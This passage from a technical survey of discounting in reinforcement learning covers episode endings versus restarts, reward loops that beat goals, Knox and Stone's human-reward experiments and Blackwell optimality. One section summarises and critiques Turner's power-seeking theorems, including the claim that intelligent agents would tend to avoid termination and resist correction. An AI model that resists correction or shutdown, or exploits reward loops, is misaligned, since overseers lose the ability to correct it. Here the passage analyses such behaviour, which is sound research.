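| Q-learning, γ = 0.8 | 0.5 million | printer |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.99 | 10.3 million | mailroom |
| Schneckenreither's method | 1.0 million | mailroom |

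With a discount factor of 0.8, the robot learned values of 3.05 for the printer and 3.01 for the mailroom, so it chose the printer, the worse trip, over a difference of about 1%. At 0.99 it chose correctly but took about twenty times longer to settle. Schneckenreither explains that the values start at zero and must grow towards the average reward multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$, here 2 times 100, before the small differences between actions become clear. The new method avoids most of this growth by learning the average separately and subtracting it.

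Slow learning gives designers a reason to lower $\gamma$, but in this task a lower $\gamma$ can make the robot choose the smaller reward. In the running example, lowering $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.95 would instead make the agent choose the goal. Whether a lower discount factor encourages exploits therefore depends on the task.

### A planner that misses its goal

Discounting can also make an agent avoid a goal even when the alternative gives no reward. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the agent minimises cost. The agent starts at position 0 in a row of six positions, numbered 0 to 5, and moves one place left or right at a time. The goal is at 5. A move from position $x$ costs $x+1$, and costs stop at the goal. Walking straight there costs $1+2+3+4+5=15$.

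The agent can also push left at position 0, which leaves it where it is at a cost of 1 per step. Without discounting, this costs an infinite amount in the end, so any sensible planner goes to the goal. With a discount factor of $\alpha$, staying costs $1/(1-\alpha)$, and it is cheaper than going when

$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha} < 1+2\alpha+3\alpha^2+4\alpha^3+5\alpha^4$$

That holds for $\alpha$ below about 0.916. At $\alpha = 0.9$, for example, the discounted cost is 10 for staying and 11.4 for walking, so an agent that minimises discounted cost stays at position 0 forever, even though the goal is five moves away and nothing blocks it.

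In the running example, by contrast, the undiscounted total favours the loop, and a moderate discount factor makes the goal the better choice. In the row of positions, the undiscounted total favours the goal, and discounting obscures the loss from never reaching it. An agent here can be arbitrarily patient and still prefer the goal, since it gives up nothing good by leaving position 0.

Georgiev and colleagues prove that whenever an agent can reach a goal but could also go round a cycle forever, some combination of costs and discount factor makes the cycle optimal, so the problem is not limited to this row. They acknowledge that choosing the discount factor carefully could avoid this, but object that doing so is only a heuristic. They prefer to minimise what they call truecost, a physical quantity such as time or energy, and stop counting at the goal. That works well for a robot that has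 to get somewhere, but would not by itself help with the running example, where the loop earns real points and the undiscounted total is the criterion that favours it.

### What the discount factor stands for

*Reinforcement Learning*, by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, interprets $\gamma$ in three ways, as an interest rate, as the probability of surviving another step, or as a mathematical convenience. How to choose $\gamma$ depends on which interpretation is used.

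If $\gamma$ represents interest, the designer should set it from the actual interest rate rather than tune it. Dewanto and Gallagher give the rate per step as $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$. In the running example, attempting the goal beats looping at rates between about 1.3% and 14.2% per step. If money earns 3% a year and a step lasts a year, the agent should attempt the goal. If a step lasts a month, the rate is about 0.25% per step and the agent should loop. A designer who dislikes that result can change the rewards but has no grounds for changing $\gamma$.

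On the survival reading, the process ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step and yields no further reward. Dewanto and Gallagher show that the expected undiscounted total before the process ends equals the discounted sum. The expected lifetime is $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. A random end leads to different behaviour from a known deadline, even when the expected number of steps is the same. With exactly 100 steps left, the agent in the running example loops for 80 and then attempts the goal. With an expected 100 steps left and a constant risk of ending, it loops until the process ends, because the expected time left is always 100 steps.

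The survival reading assumes that the risk is the same whatever the agent does, which is often unrealistic. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the chance of continuing depend on the state and action, so the discount factor does too, which can change the ranking. Suppose each step of the attempt carries a 10% risk of ending everything and each round of the loop only 5%. The attempt is then worth 13.5 points and the loop 20, so the loop wins, although the attempt would win if both risks were 5% or both were 10%. A designer who reads $\gamma$ as survival should estimate the risk of each course of action separately.

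The remaining reading treats $\gamma$ as a convenience. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, discounting not only keeps the return finite but also makes the equation for the best values a contraction. This means that each round of recalculating the values shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of $\gamma$, so the values converge to a single answer from any starting guess. For the start state, the equation is

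$$v = \max(1+\gamma v,\ 100\gamma^{19})$$

Without discounting, the Bellman optimality equation had no finite solution. At $\gamma=0.95$ its only solution is 37.7, the value of the attempt, and at $\gamma=0.99$ it is 100, the value of the loop. The convergence guarantee is weaker for patient agents, since halving the error can take 69 rounds of value iteration at $\gamma=0.99$, compared with 14 at $\gamma=0.95$.

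Mathematical convenience cannot justify one value of the discount factor $\gamma$ over another, because the mathematics works equally well for any $\gamma$ below 1. Yet a small difference in $\gamma$ can change which path is better. In Kaelbling and colleagues' test environment, the agent chooses between paths that end in different steady rewards. At $\gamma=0.9$, a path that leads to 10 points per step has a discounted return of 59.0, while one that leads to 11 points per step but takes one step longer has a return of 58.5. At $\gamma=0.91$, the second path has the higher return.

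Dewanto and Gallagher favour setting $\gamma$ close enough to 1 that raising it further no longer changes the best policy. In the ending task, the best policy under that rule is the loop.

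## Whether reaching the goal ends the task or restarts it

At $\gamma=0.99$, the agent keeps looping when an attempt at the goal ends the task, because it would give up all later rewards from the loop, worth 100 points, for an expected prize worth only 82.6. If the agent instead returns to the start after the attempt, it misses only 20 steps of loop rewards, worth 18.2 points, and the expected prize is worth more than four times as much.

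### The example with restarts

In the restarting task, an agent that always attempts the goal expects 100 points on step 20, another 100 on step 40, and so on. Its discounted return is

$$100\gamma^{19} + 100\gamma^{39} + 100\gamma^{59} + \dots = \frac{100\gamma^{19}}{1-\gamma^{20}}$$

Looping forever is still worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the attempt wins when

$$\frac{100\,\gamma^{19}(1-\gamma)}{1-\gamma^{20}} > 1$$

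This holds for every $\gamma$ above about 0.871. The upper limit of 0.987 has disappeared.

| γ | Loop forever | One attempt, then the task ends | Attempts forever, with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 13.5 | 15.4 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 37.7 | 58.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 82.6 | 453.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 98.1 | 4,953 |

The lower limit hardly moves (it was 0.876 in the ending task) because an agent that impatient gives the second prize only about 6% of the weight of the first. To see why there is no upper limit, divide the condition through by $\gamma^{19}$ and rearrange it:

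$$100 > 1 + \frac{1}{\gamma} + \frac{1}{\gamma^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{\gamma^{19}}$$

The right side falls steadily towards 20 as $\gamma$ rises to 1, so more patience always favours the goal. For a very patient agent, the attempts are worth almost five times as much as the loop, because they average 5 points per step in the long run and the loop earns 1.

Even with a restart, an expected prize of 20 points or less loses to the loop at every discount factor, because the right side never drops below 20. In the ending task, the prize had to be at least about 53 points to win at even one value of $\gamma$. For long attempts, a restart lowers this minimum by a factor of about 2.7.

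Restarts also remove the agent's reason to delay the goal when it knows the deadline. With 500 steps left in the ending task, the agent's best plan was to loop 480 times and then make one attempt, for 580 points. With restarts, it can make 25 attempts and expect 2,500 points.

### Slow and costly resets

A real reset often takes time. Someone may have to carry a robot back to its starting position, for example. Suppose the agent waits $d$ steps after each attempt, earning nothing, before it can choose again. One round of attempt and reset then takes $20+d$ steps and pays 100 points on average, so in the long run the attempt wins when

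$$\frac{100}{20+d} > 1, \qquad \text{that is, when } d < 80$$

A task that ends at the goal is the extreme case in which the delay $d$ is infinite. When the delay is less than 80 steps, $\gamma$ still has no upper limit. For longer delays there is a limit, which is about 0.995 at $d=100$ and falls towards the ending task's 0.987 as $d$ grows.

At $\gamma=0.99$, the agent still prefers the goal for delays of up to 154 steps, even though the loop has the higher long-run rate once the delay exceeds 80. The points the agent loses by waiting come after the prize, so discounting shrinks them more.

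A reset can deduct points instead of taking time. If each reset deducts $c$ points, the attempt earns $(100-c)/20$ per step in the long run and is the better choice when $c$ is below 80. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, used such penalties with five simulated robots learning to run. A fall usually ends the episode in standard training, but Wan and colleagues treated it as an ordinary transition back to the start, with a penalty of 10 points.

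On the restarting task, agents trained with these restarts did better than agents trained on the version where a fall ends the task. They fell more often but chose actions that gave more reward. This fits the calculation above, because the robot loses all later reward if a fall ends the task, but much less if it leads to a restart. Raising the penalty made resets rarer and, more surprisingly, sometimes raised the total reward. This suggests that the penalty affects how well the agents learn as well as what they should prefer.

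Some of the benefit of resets in these experiments came from freeing stuck agents rather than from the ranking of policies. Wan and colleagues found that agents often got stuck on tasks without resets. A simulated humanoid meant to stand up stayed near the ground for long periods, although it could in principle have left that position. Sending the agent back to the start at random, with a probability of 1% or less per step, usually improved the results substantially. When agents could choose when to reset, some barely beat random behaviour.

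### What an end is worth

Receiving no further reward is worse than continuing for an agent that expects to gain points, but better for one that expects to lose them. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a version of this for an idealised agent that knows its environment exactly and maximises expected discounted reward. They first show that if the interaction stops, the agent ranks its policies as though it had entered a state that gives zero reward forever. The zero follows from the absence of later rewards, so nobody has to write it into the reward function.

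If rewards are never negative, and some available action has a positive value, the agent avoids any action that is certain to end the interaction immediately. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore reverses the agent's behaviour. Martin and colleagues warn that no computer could run the agents they study, and that practical agents may behave differently.

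The running example shows the same reversal. If we subtract 2 points from the reward on every step before the task ends, the loop yields −1 per step, for a discounted total of −100 at $\gamma=0.99$. A 20-step attempt at the goal with no prize would yield −2 per step, for a discounted total of about −36. The agent would therefore attempt the goal even without a prize, just to end the task.

In the restarting task, the same subtraction doesn't change how the policies rank, because every policy loses 2 points on every step forever. Shifting all the rewards by a constant therefore changes the problem only if the task ends. A large shift can still make learning harder, though. Wan and colleagues found that all the algorithms they tested did poorly when the rewards shared a large offset, unless the algorithm estimated the average reward and subtracted it.

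### Agents trained by human reward

An agent that learns from a person's approval is likely to receive more positive than negative reward. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) studies the consequences. Its first experiments had already appeared in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, and most of the later ones in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*. The agents were simple by current standards, but the experiments still directly test the difference between ending the task at the goal and restarting it.

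A trainer watched the agent and pressed one key to give a reward of 1 point and another to give a punishment of −1. The program learned to predict the trainer's feedback for each action in each state, and the agent treated these predictions as its reward. Knox and Stone looked back at 46 people who had trained earlier agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car. Of these, 45 had given more reward than punishment and the other had given equal amounts, even though some of the Tetris agents could hardly clear a line.

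If people reward generously, some route that leads back to its own beginning will probably have a positive total. Knox and Stone call this a *positive circuit*, and it is the same thing as a loop in the sense used here. At $\gamma=1$ it beats any goal that ends the task, as in the running example. Knox and Stone also give an example at $\gamma=0.99$. A circuit that pays an average of 0.5 points per step is worth

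$$\frac{0.5}{1-0.99} = 50$$

If the route to the goal also gives a reward of 0.5 per step, the agent will take the last step only if it is worth more than 50 points, and a single key press is worth 1.

The problem also explains why earlier projects with human trainers used low values of $\gamma$, a habit that nobody had remarked on. Designers who use a programmed reward rarely set $\gamma$ below 0.9, but these projects used values such as 0.7 and 0.75, and one family of agents used 0. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away had a weight of about 0.13. Presumably the designers had found that low values worked without knowing why.

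The first experiment used *mountain car*, a standard test in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Knox and Stone took 19 reward models from people who had already trained agents on this task. They kept each model fixed, trained a new agent on it for 4,000 episodes, and repeated this at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. An episode stopped after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top.

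At $\gamma=1$, all 19 models led to the worst possible score over the last 500 episodes, and at $\gamma=0.99$, 18 of them did. Knox and Stone watched agents from five of the models at $\gamma=1$, and every one was moving in a circuit. All 19 models also gave more reward per episode at $\gamma=1$ than at $\gamma=0$, even though the agents at $\gamma=1$ failed the task.

This is good evidence about the criterion, since only the discount factor changed. However, the original trainers taught agents with $\gamma=0$, and they might have given different rewards to an agent that looked further ahead. In the second experiment, people therefore trained agents live at each discount factor.

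The agent moved on a board of 30 cells, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. Knox and Stone recruited trainers online and randomly assigned each one a discount factor. After exclusions, 10 trainers remained at $\gamma=0$, 8 at 0.7, 10 at 0.9, 7 at 0.99 and 7 at 1. A session ended when the agent had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps.

Success fell as the discount factor rose. Knox and Stone used Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, to compare how many agents reached the goal all five times. The difference between $\gamma=0$ and $\gamma=1$ was very unlikely to be due to chance ($p=0.0006$), the difference between 0 and 0.9 was fairly unlikely to be ($p=0.0325$), and the difference between 0 and 0.7 could easily have been ($p=0.4444$).

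At every discount factor, the agents that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than all the agents that did. Some trainers noticed that praise was not working, and one in the $\gamma=0.9$ group reported that only the punishment key had any effect. Most trainers at discount factors of 0.99 and 1 punished more than they rewarded, although two thirds of all trainers rewarded more than they punished.

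The board was small enough for Knox and Stone to check all 42 reward models for circuits, and they found at least one positive circuit in 35 of them (83.3%). A preview earlier in the same article gives 86.6%, which does not match the count. Half of the trainers who mostly punished had also created a positive circuit. An agent that maximised its undiscounted total reward on any of these 35 models would never choose to finish.

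### The same board with a restart

Knox and Stone then made one change, so that reaching the goal moved the agent back to the start and the agent counted the rewards after that move towards the same return. They describe this as making the goal "a gateway to more opportunity to accrue reward". The groups were larger this time, with 20, 21, 20, 23 and 23 trainers from the lowest discount factor to the highest.

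For $\gamma$ below 1, performance no longer depended on $\gamma$. The agents at 0.99, previously among the worst, had the highest rate of full success. The rate was lower at $\gamma=1$, but that setting was unlikely to work well because undiscounted totals over unlimited time are infinite in this task. No two groups differed significantly, though the gap between 0.99 and 1 came close ($p=0.0574$). Generous trainers also no longer did worse.

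Finding no differences between groups of about 20 is weaker evidence than finding a clear one. Still, the contrast with the first version of the board is large, as expected from the arithmetic. When the task restarts, the agent compares the circuit with the route to the goal by the reward each gives over time. A trainer's general generosity raises both about equally, so it cancels out.

Lowering the discount factor $\gamma$ also avoids the exploit, without a restart, but it leaves the agent less able to adapt to new situations. Knox and Stone tested the successfully trained agents by placing an obstacle on the shortest route, which they had not been trained for, and giving each agent 100 steps to find another way. At $\gamma=0.99$, 9 of 19 agents reached the goal. At 0.9, 1 of 14 did, and below that none did. An agent with a short horizon apparently learns which moves its trainer likes, while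 one with a longer horizon can also learn where the trainer wants it to go.

### Where the restart helped less

The agents above could recalculate the value of all 30 cells about 40 times per step. No program can do this on a large task, so Knox and Stone built a second agent that mostly updated the cells near its current position. Many common learning algorithms have this local bias.

With restarts and $\gamma=0.99$, the agents that updated every cell took a median of 70 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 250 for the locally biased agents. For the locally biased agents, restarting the task at the goal was no better than ending it on any of the three main measures. Restarts may have helped later in training, when 4 of 11 agents with restarts relapsed after a perfect run, compared with 7 of 9 without them, but these groups are too small to be sure.

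Knox and Stone suspect that generous rewards again caused the failure. All the values started at zero, so cells where the trainer had rewarded the agent looked better than cells it had never visited. The agent therefore stayed near where it started, and the trainer never got to reward the cells near the goal, so their values remained at zero. Knox and Stone's maps of the learned values support this explanation. The failure resembles the one Çağatan and Zhao found with language models on the boat-race board. In both cases the agent settles into a loop because it hasn't discovered how much reward the alternative gives, and changing what happens after the goal doesn't fix that.

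In mountain car, with the 19 old reward models and a learning algorithm that also had a local bias, restarts improved performance at every discount factor $\gamma$ from 0.3 up, by as much as 153 steps per episode at 0.99. But performance still declined as $\gamma$ rose above 0.7, and it was especially poor above 0.9.

The last experiment added a pit closer to the start than the goal was. Reaching either one ended the episode in the ending version and sent the agent back to the start in the restarting version. Knox and Stone added the pit because trainers on the original ending board could succeed crudely by punishing everything. The agent would then head for the goal to stop the punishment, as one would expect from Martin and colleagues' theorem. With a pit nearby, an agent that gains by ending the episode will jump into the pit instead.

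All agents used $\gamma=0.99$, with 14 to 16 in each group. Among agents that updated every cell, far more reached the goal ten times with restarts than without ($p<0.0001$). This is the cleanest comparison in the series because the two groups trained side by side and differed only in what happened after the pit or the goal. Among the locally biased agents, the difference was again too small to distinguish from chance.

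Oddly, when reaching the goal ended the task, the locally biased agents did better than those that planned well ($p=0.0365$). Knox and Stone think the poorer planners were less likely to find the positive circuits. If an exploit scores highest under a criterion, a less capable optimiser may be more useful.

They advised giving an agent a low discount factor or letting it experience the task as a restarting one. For practical applications at the time, they recommended the low discount factor because they had no solution for local bias.

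### A theorem about terminal states

Knox and Stone's agents avoided the goal because they received zero reward at the end and more from their trainers. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a different reason for an agent to avoid an end, without assuming that the end gives zero reward.

In their framework, rewards belong to states. A *terminal state* is like the absorbing state of the ending task, except that it can give any reward on every step after the agent arrives. The agent maximises its reward rate, so only where it settles in the long run matters.

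If an agent can settle in any of four places, one of them terminal, and each gives a different reward per step, the best policy is to go to the one that gives the most. Across all the ways of assigning the four rewards to the four places, the terminal state is best in only a quarter of cases. With a thousand places, it would be best in one case in a thousand.

Turner and colleagues prove a weaker statement that covers many more environments. The values of any reward function can be reassigned to the states in different ways. If the agent can reach the terminal state and at least one other state where it can stay put, at least as many of these reassignments make it optimal to settle somewhere other than the terminal state as to settle in it. In this sense, average-optimal policies "tend" to avoid terminal states. In their Pac-Man example, the "game over" screen is a single terminal state,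 while a living player can still reach thousands of different long-run patterns of behaviour, so for most reward functions it is better not to die immediately.

The theorem implies little about the running example. When reaching the goal ends the task, the agent can settle only at the start or in the absorbing state. Swapping the rewards of those two states reverses their ranking, so neither ranks higher under more reassignments. With the example's rewards, looping at the start is better because it gives 1 and the absorbing state gives 0. When reaching the goal restarts the task, the goal is not terminal, so the theorem gives the agent no reason to avoid it.

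The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, an agent that observes its state fully, and a policy that is exactly optimal for the reward rate. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that many real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They say they have not proved that real agents will seek power, but they expect their main conclusions to generalise and conjecture a similar result for discount factors close to 1.

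A bigger obstacle to applying the theorem to trained agents is that "most" refers to most reassignments of rewards, and designers do not pick a reward function by shuffling rewards. They usually try to write one that makes the agent do the task, and some will deliberately make stopping attractive. Turner and colleagues also raise this point, and reply that it may be hard to write a reward function that avoids the tendency.

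Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends the argument beyond optimal policies to any decision procedure that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing its parameters. He argues that useful training processes are often of this kind, and concludes that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction. This version no longer assumes perfect optimality, but it still relies on counting, now over parameter settings. Whether it predicts what a given trained agent will do depends on whether training selects settings roughly as an even random draw would, and a theorem about the environment cannot establish that.

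### Time limits

Most training runs cut episodes off after a fixed number of steps, often just to give the agent varied experience. Whether the program treats the cut-off as the end of the task can change what the agent learns to prefer.

Many algorithms learn the value of a state by *bootstrapping*. After each step, they move their estimate for the old state towards the reward plus $\gamma$ times their estimate for the new state. At a true end there is nothing more to earn, so they use the reward alone. At a cut-off, the programmer can choose between three treatments:

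- Adding nothing for the future treats the cut-off as a true end.
- Adding the estimated value of the state where the episode stopped treats the cut-off as an interruption. Pardo and colleagues call this *partial-episode bootstrapping*.
- Adding the estimated value of the start state treats the reset as part of the task. Knox and Stone's restart at the goal works this way.

Pardo and colleagues compared the first two on a small board with two goals, using a discount factor of 0.99 for both. Reaching one goal earned 50 points and the other 20, and each move lost 1 point. Episodes began from random cells and stopped after three steps. An agent that treated the cut-off as a true end, and couldn't see the time left, always headed for the nearer goal. An agent that bootstrapped at the cut-off headed for the 50-point goal from every cell, even though it had never experienced more than three steps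 in an episode.

The result also holds for simulated robots. A one-legged hopping robot trained with partial-episode bootstrapping, in episodes of only 200 steps, learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from the same change with the usual limit of 1,000 steps. The improvements were largest for two robots that often lasted until the limit, which makes sense because how a cut-off is treated matters only if the agent reaches it.

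Bootstrapping can't supply information that the agent never collects. If every episode of the running example began at the start state and stopped after 15 steps, the agent would never encounter the prize, so it couldn't learn to pursue it, however the cut-off was handled. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend starting episodes from varied states.

A longer limit can reverse the choice in the running example. In the ending task at $\gamma=0.99$, with episodes cut off after 100 steps, an agent that can't see the clock might have to choose between looping throughout and attempting the goal at once. If the cut-off counts as a true end, looping is worth 63.4 points and the attempt 82.6, so the attempt is better. If the program bootstraps at the cut-off, looping is worth the full 100 and becomes the better choice. Pardo and colleagues' method is right for a task with no real time limit, but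 here it favours looping, which the designer doesn't want.

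## Average reward and when it agrees with discounting

Ranking policies by reward rate requires neither a deadline nor a discount factor. In the restarting task, an agent that always attempts the goal earns an expected 100 points every 20 steps, or 5 per step, while the loop earns 1. In the ending task, an attempt earns an expected 100 points and then nothing forever, so its rate is 0 and the loop ranks higher. A larger finite prize wouldn't change this ranking, because it would also average out to 0 over unlimited time.

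Very patient discounted agents make the same two choices. We can see why, and how patient they have to be, by splitting the discounted return into one part that depends on the reward rate and another that depends on early rewards.

### Gain and bias

The reward rate is also called the *gain*. The *bias* of a policy from state $s$ is the extra reward that the policy collects compared with earning its gain on every step from the start:

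$$h_\pi(s) = \lim_{N\to\infty} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} \bigl(R_t - \rho(\pi)\bigr) \,\middle|\, S_1 = s\right]$$

The loop's reward on every step equals its gain, so its bias is 0. A single attempt in the task that ends has a gain of 0, so its bias is the expected prize of 100 points.

For repeated attempts in the restarting task, the running sum falls by 5 on each of the first 19 steps, reaching −95, and then the prize returns it to 0. The sum never converges, so the bias is its average over the cycle, −47.5. It is negative because the agent has to wait for its reward. An agent already ten steps into an attempt has a bias of +2.5, although its gain is still 5.

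If two policies have the same gain, the difference between their biases is one policy's average lead over the other in cumulative reward. Jonsson's average overtaking rule therefore ranks policies of equal gain by their bias.

### The optimality equation

When the best achievable gain is the same from every state, the best policy satisfies

$$g + h(s) = \max_a\left[r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s')\right]$$

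Here $g$ is the best gain, $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $p(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that this action leads to state $s'$. The relative value $h(s)$ measures how good it is to be in state $s$ compared with other states. The sum is the expected relative value of the next state, and the maximum is over actions.

The average-reward formulation uses no discount factor and compares each step's reward with $g$, the average number of points the agent could earn per step. An action that earns less than $g$ can still be best if it leads to a state that is better by at least the shortfall.

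Only differences in $h$ matter, so we can set $h$ to 0 at the start state of the restarting task. Going once around the attempt gives $20g = 100$, so $g=5$, and the state reached after $i$ steps has $h = 5i$. At the start, the equation becomes

$$5 + 0 = \max(1 + 0,\ 0 + 5)$$

The 1 is for the loop, which gives the agent a point and leaves it where it was. The 5 is for the first step of the attempt, which gives no points but brings the agent closer to the prize. Each round of the loop therefore puts the agent 4 points further behind the best policy.

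The equation has no solution in the ending task. In the absorbing state it becomes $g + h = 0 + h$, so $g = 0$. At the start it then requires $h \ge 1 + h$, which is impossible. Total return over unlimited time had the same problem.

The trouble is that the best gain now depends on where the agent is. It is 1 at the start and 0 once an attempt has begun. An extra equation is needed to handle this:

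$$g(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,g(s')$$

The agent first keeps only the actions that preserve the best achievable gain, then applies the original equation to them, with $g(s)$ in place of $g$. At the start, the extra equation rules out the attempt regardless of the size of the prize.

### What the average leaves out

Nothing that happens in a finite stretch of time affects the average. An agent that wastes its first million steps and then loops has a gain of 1, the same as an agent that loops immediately. Hutter calls this obvious, but also a problem.

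*Models of Optimal Behavior* describes a fix called *bias optimality*, which maximises the gain and breaks ties by the bias. The wasteful agent has a bias of −1,000,000, so it ranks below the agent that starts looping immediately. If the loop in the ending task gave no reward, looping and attempting the goal would both have a gain of 0, and the attempt would rank higher because its bias is 100.

But bias only breaks ties between policies with the same average reward. If the loop paid 0.001 points per step, it would again beat every finite prize, so a designer can't rely on bias optimality to make an agent give weight to a large one-off reward.

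Biases can also tie. Suppose the loop gives no reward and the agent can choose between a 10-step and a 20-step attempt, each with an expected prize of 100 points. Both have a gain of 0 and a bias of 100, but an agent that discounts would prefer the shorter one. Dewanto and Gallagher describe a sequence of criteria that Arthur Veinott introduced in 1969. The first compares gains, the second compares biases, and each later criterion breaks ties that remain. A task with finitely many states needs only finitely many of these criteria.

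If every policy eventually ends the task, every policy has a gain of 0, so the average cannot rank them. Dewanto and Gallagher suggest adding a reset state that sends the agent back to the start. On two small episodic tasks, average-reward Q-learning with resets reached the same performance as total-reward Q-learning without them, and did so faster.

Their conversion requires every policy to reach the end. The running example breaks this condition because an agent that loops never finishes. Adding a restart reverses the ranking. Even when every policy finishes, maximising reward per step can favour a short episode over a longer one with a larger total reward.

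### Splitting a discounted return

In a finite MDP, the discounted return of a policy that doesn't change over time splits into three parts:

$$V_\gamma(\pi,s) = \frac{\rho(\pi,s)}{1-\gamma} + h_\pi(s) + e(\gamma)$$

The remainder $e(\gamma)$ also depends on the policy and the state, but it vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Dewanto and Gallagher trace this form to Blackwell's 1962 paper. For the running example, the parts are as follows:

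| Policy | γ | Gain/(1−γ) | Bias | Remainder | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with restarts | 0.9 | 50 | −47.5 | 12.9 | 15.4 |
| Attempts with restarts | 0.99 | 500 | −47.5 | 1.2 | 453.7 |
| One attempt, then the end | 0.9 | 0 | 100 | −86.5 | 13.5 |
| One attempt, then the end | 0.99 | 0 | 100 | −17.4 | 82.6 |
| Loop | 0.99 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

As $\gamma$ rises, the gain part of the return grows without limit but the bias stays fixed. A policy with a higher gain must therefore win eventually, however far behind its bias puts it. If we neglect the remainder, this happens when

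$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{\text{bias shortfall}}{\text{gain advantage}}$$

In the ending task, the loop has a gain advantage of 1 and a bias shortfall of 100, so it should have the higher discounted return at effective horizons above 100 steps, or $\gamma$ above 0.99. The exact threshold is 0.987. The estimate is worse for the restarting task, where it gives 0.916 and the exact threshold is 0.871, because the remainder is still large at such low discount factors.

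The gain part also slowed Q-learning at high $\gamma$ in the printer and mailroom task. *Reward Centering* (2024) proposes removing most of the gain part by subtracting the observed average reward from every reward, and reports that the benefit grows as $\gamma$ approaches 1. When Wan and colleagues tested this change on simulated robots, it raised the reward rate by 10.76% on average across the algorithms they tried.

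### Blackwell optimality

A policy is *Blackwell optimal* if it is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. In the running example, making repeated attempts is Blackwell optimal if there are restarts, and staying in the loop is Blackwell optimal if there are none.

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) defines the *Blackwell discount factor* as the smallest threshold above which the discounted-optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. Here it is about 0.871 with restarts, because the attempt is optimal at every higher discount factor, and about 0.987 without restarts, because the loop is optimal at every higher discount factor.

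They prove that this threshold exists, and is below 1, in every finite MDP. The discounted return of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$, so the returns of two policies are equal either at every $\gamma$ or at only finitely many values. A finite MDP also has finitely many policies to compare, so there is a last value of $\gamma$ at which any two of them cross, and the ranking doesn't change above it.

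The definition is stricter than it may look. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between three actions with discounted returns of

$$1, \qquad 6\gamma - 8\gamma^2, \qquad \tfrac{8}{3}\gamma - \tfrac{16}{9}\gamma^2$$

The action worth 1 is optimal from $\gamma = 1/2$ upwards and is the only Blackwell-optimal action. But at $\gamma = 3/4$ the last action ties with it, so a planner using that discount factor might return the wrong action. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4, not 1/2. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that earlier work, including Dewanto and Gallagher's, often overlooked this distinction.

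Grand-Clément and Petrik also show that the ranking of two policies can reverse any number of times, at any chosen values of $\gamma$, before it settles.

In a finite MDP, every Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest possible gain. Solving the discounted problem with a discount factor above the threshold therefore also solves the average-reward problem, but it is hard to know where the threshold is.

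### How close to 1 the threshold can be

The threshold is close to 1 when a small gain advantage has to make up for a large bias shortfall. Suppose one loop gives 1 point per step and another gives 1.000001, but switching to the better one loses a point. An agent needs an effective horizon of about a million steps before switching is worthwhile. Since the difference between the loops can be arbitrarily small, any general bound on the threshold requires a limit on how finely rewards and probabilities can vary.

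Grand-Clément and Petrik derive such a bound for rewards and probabilities that are fractions with a common denominator. It holds for any structure of states, but it is very loose. If we replace the prize in the ending task with its expected value, the bound only guarantees that the threshold is below $1 - 3\times10^{-704}$, while the true threshold is 0.987.

Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, improved this considerably. They express the threshold as an interest rate, $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, and prove that it is at least

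$$\frac{1}{4WM^{n-1}\binom{n+1}{\lfloor (n+1)/2\rfloor}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of states, the rewards are whole numbers of size at most $W$, and $M$ is the common denominator of the probabilities. The gain in precision comes from comparing only pairs of policies that differ in a single state. For the ending task, with $n=21$, $W=100$ and $M=1$, the bound is about $3.5\times10^{-9}$ per step, still far below the true threshold of about 1.3%.

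Some tasks do need such patience, though. Allamigeon and colleagues construct one that resembles attempting a very unlikely goal. With 10 states and $M=10$, the agent can stay at the start and score 0, or give up 1 point for a 1 in 10 chance of advancing. Each later stage also has a 1 in 10 chance of success, and any failure sends the agent back to the start. After nine successes in a row, it earns 1 point per step forever.

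An agent that keeps paying is certain to reach the goal eventually, so its gain is 1, while the gain from staying is 0. But on average it pays a billion times first. Only agents with effective horizons above about a billion steps prefer to pay, and the required horizon grows tenfold with each extra stage. This growth matches the $M^{n-1}$ in the general bound, though it is an open problem whether the remaining factor is necessary.

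Allamigeon and colleagues cite an earlier result that in deterministic tasks, where nothing happens by chance, an effective horizon of $8Wn^3$ steps is always enough to find a policy with the best gain. Longer horizons matter only for breaking ties in gain, though breaking every tie can still require a horizon that grows faster than any power of $n$.

### Three actions under three criteria

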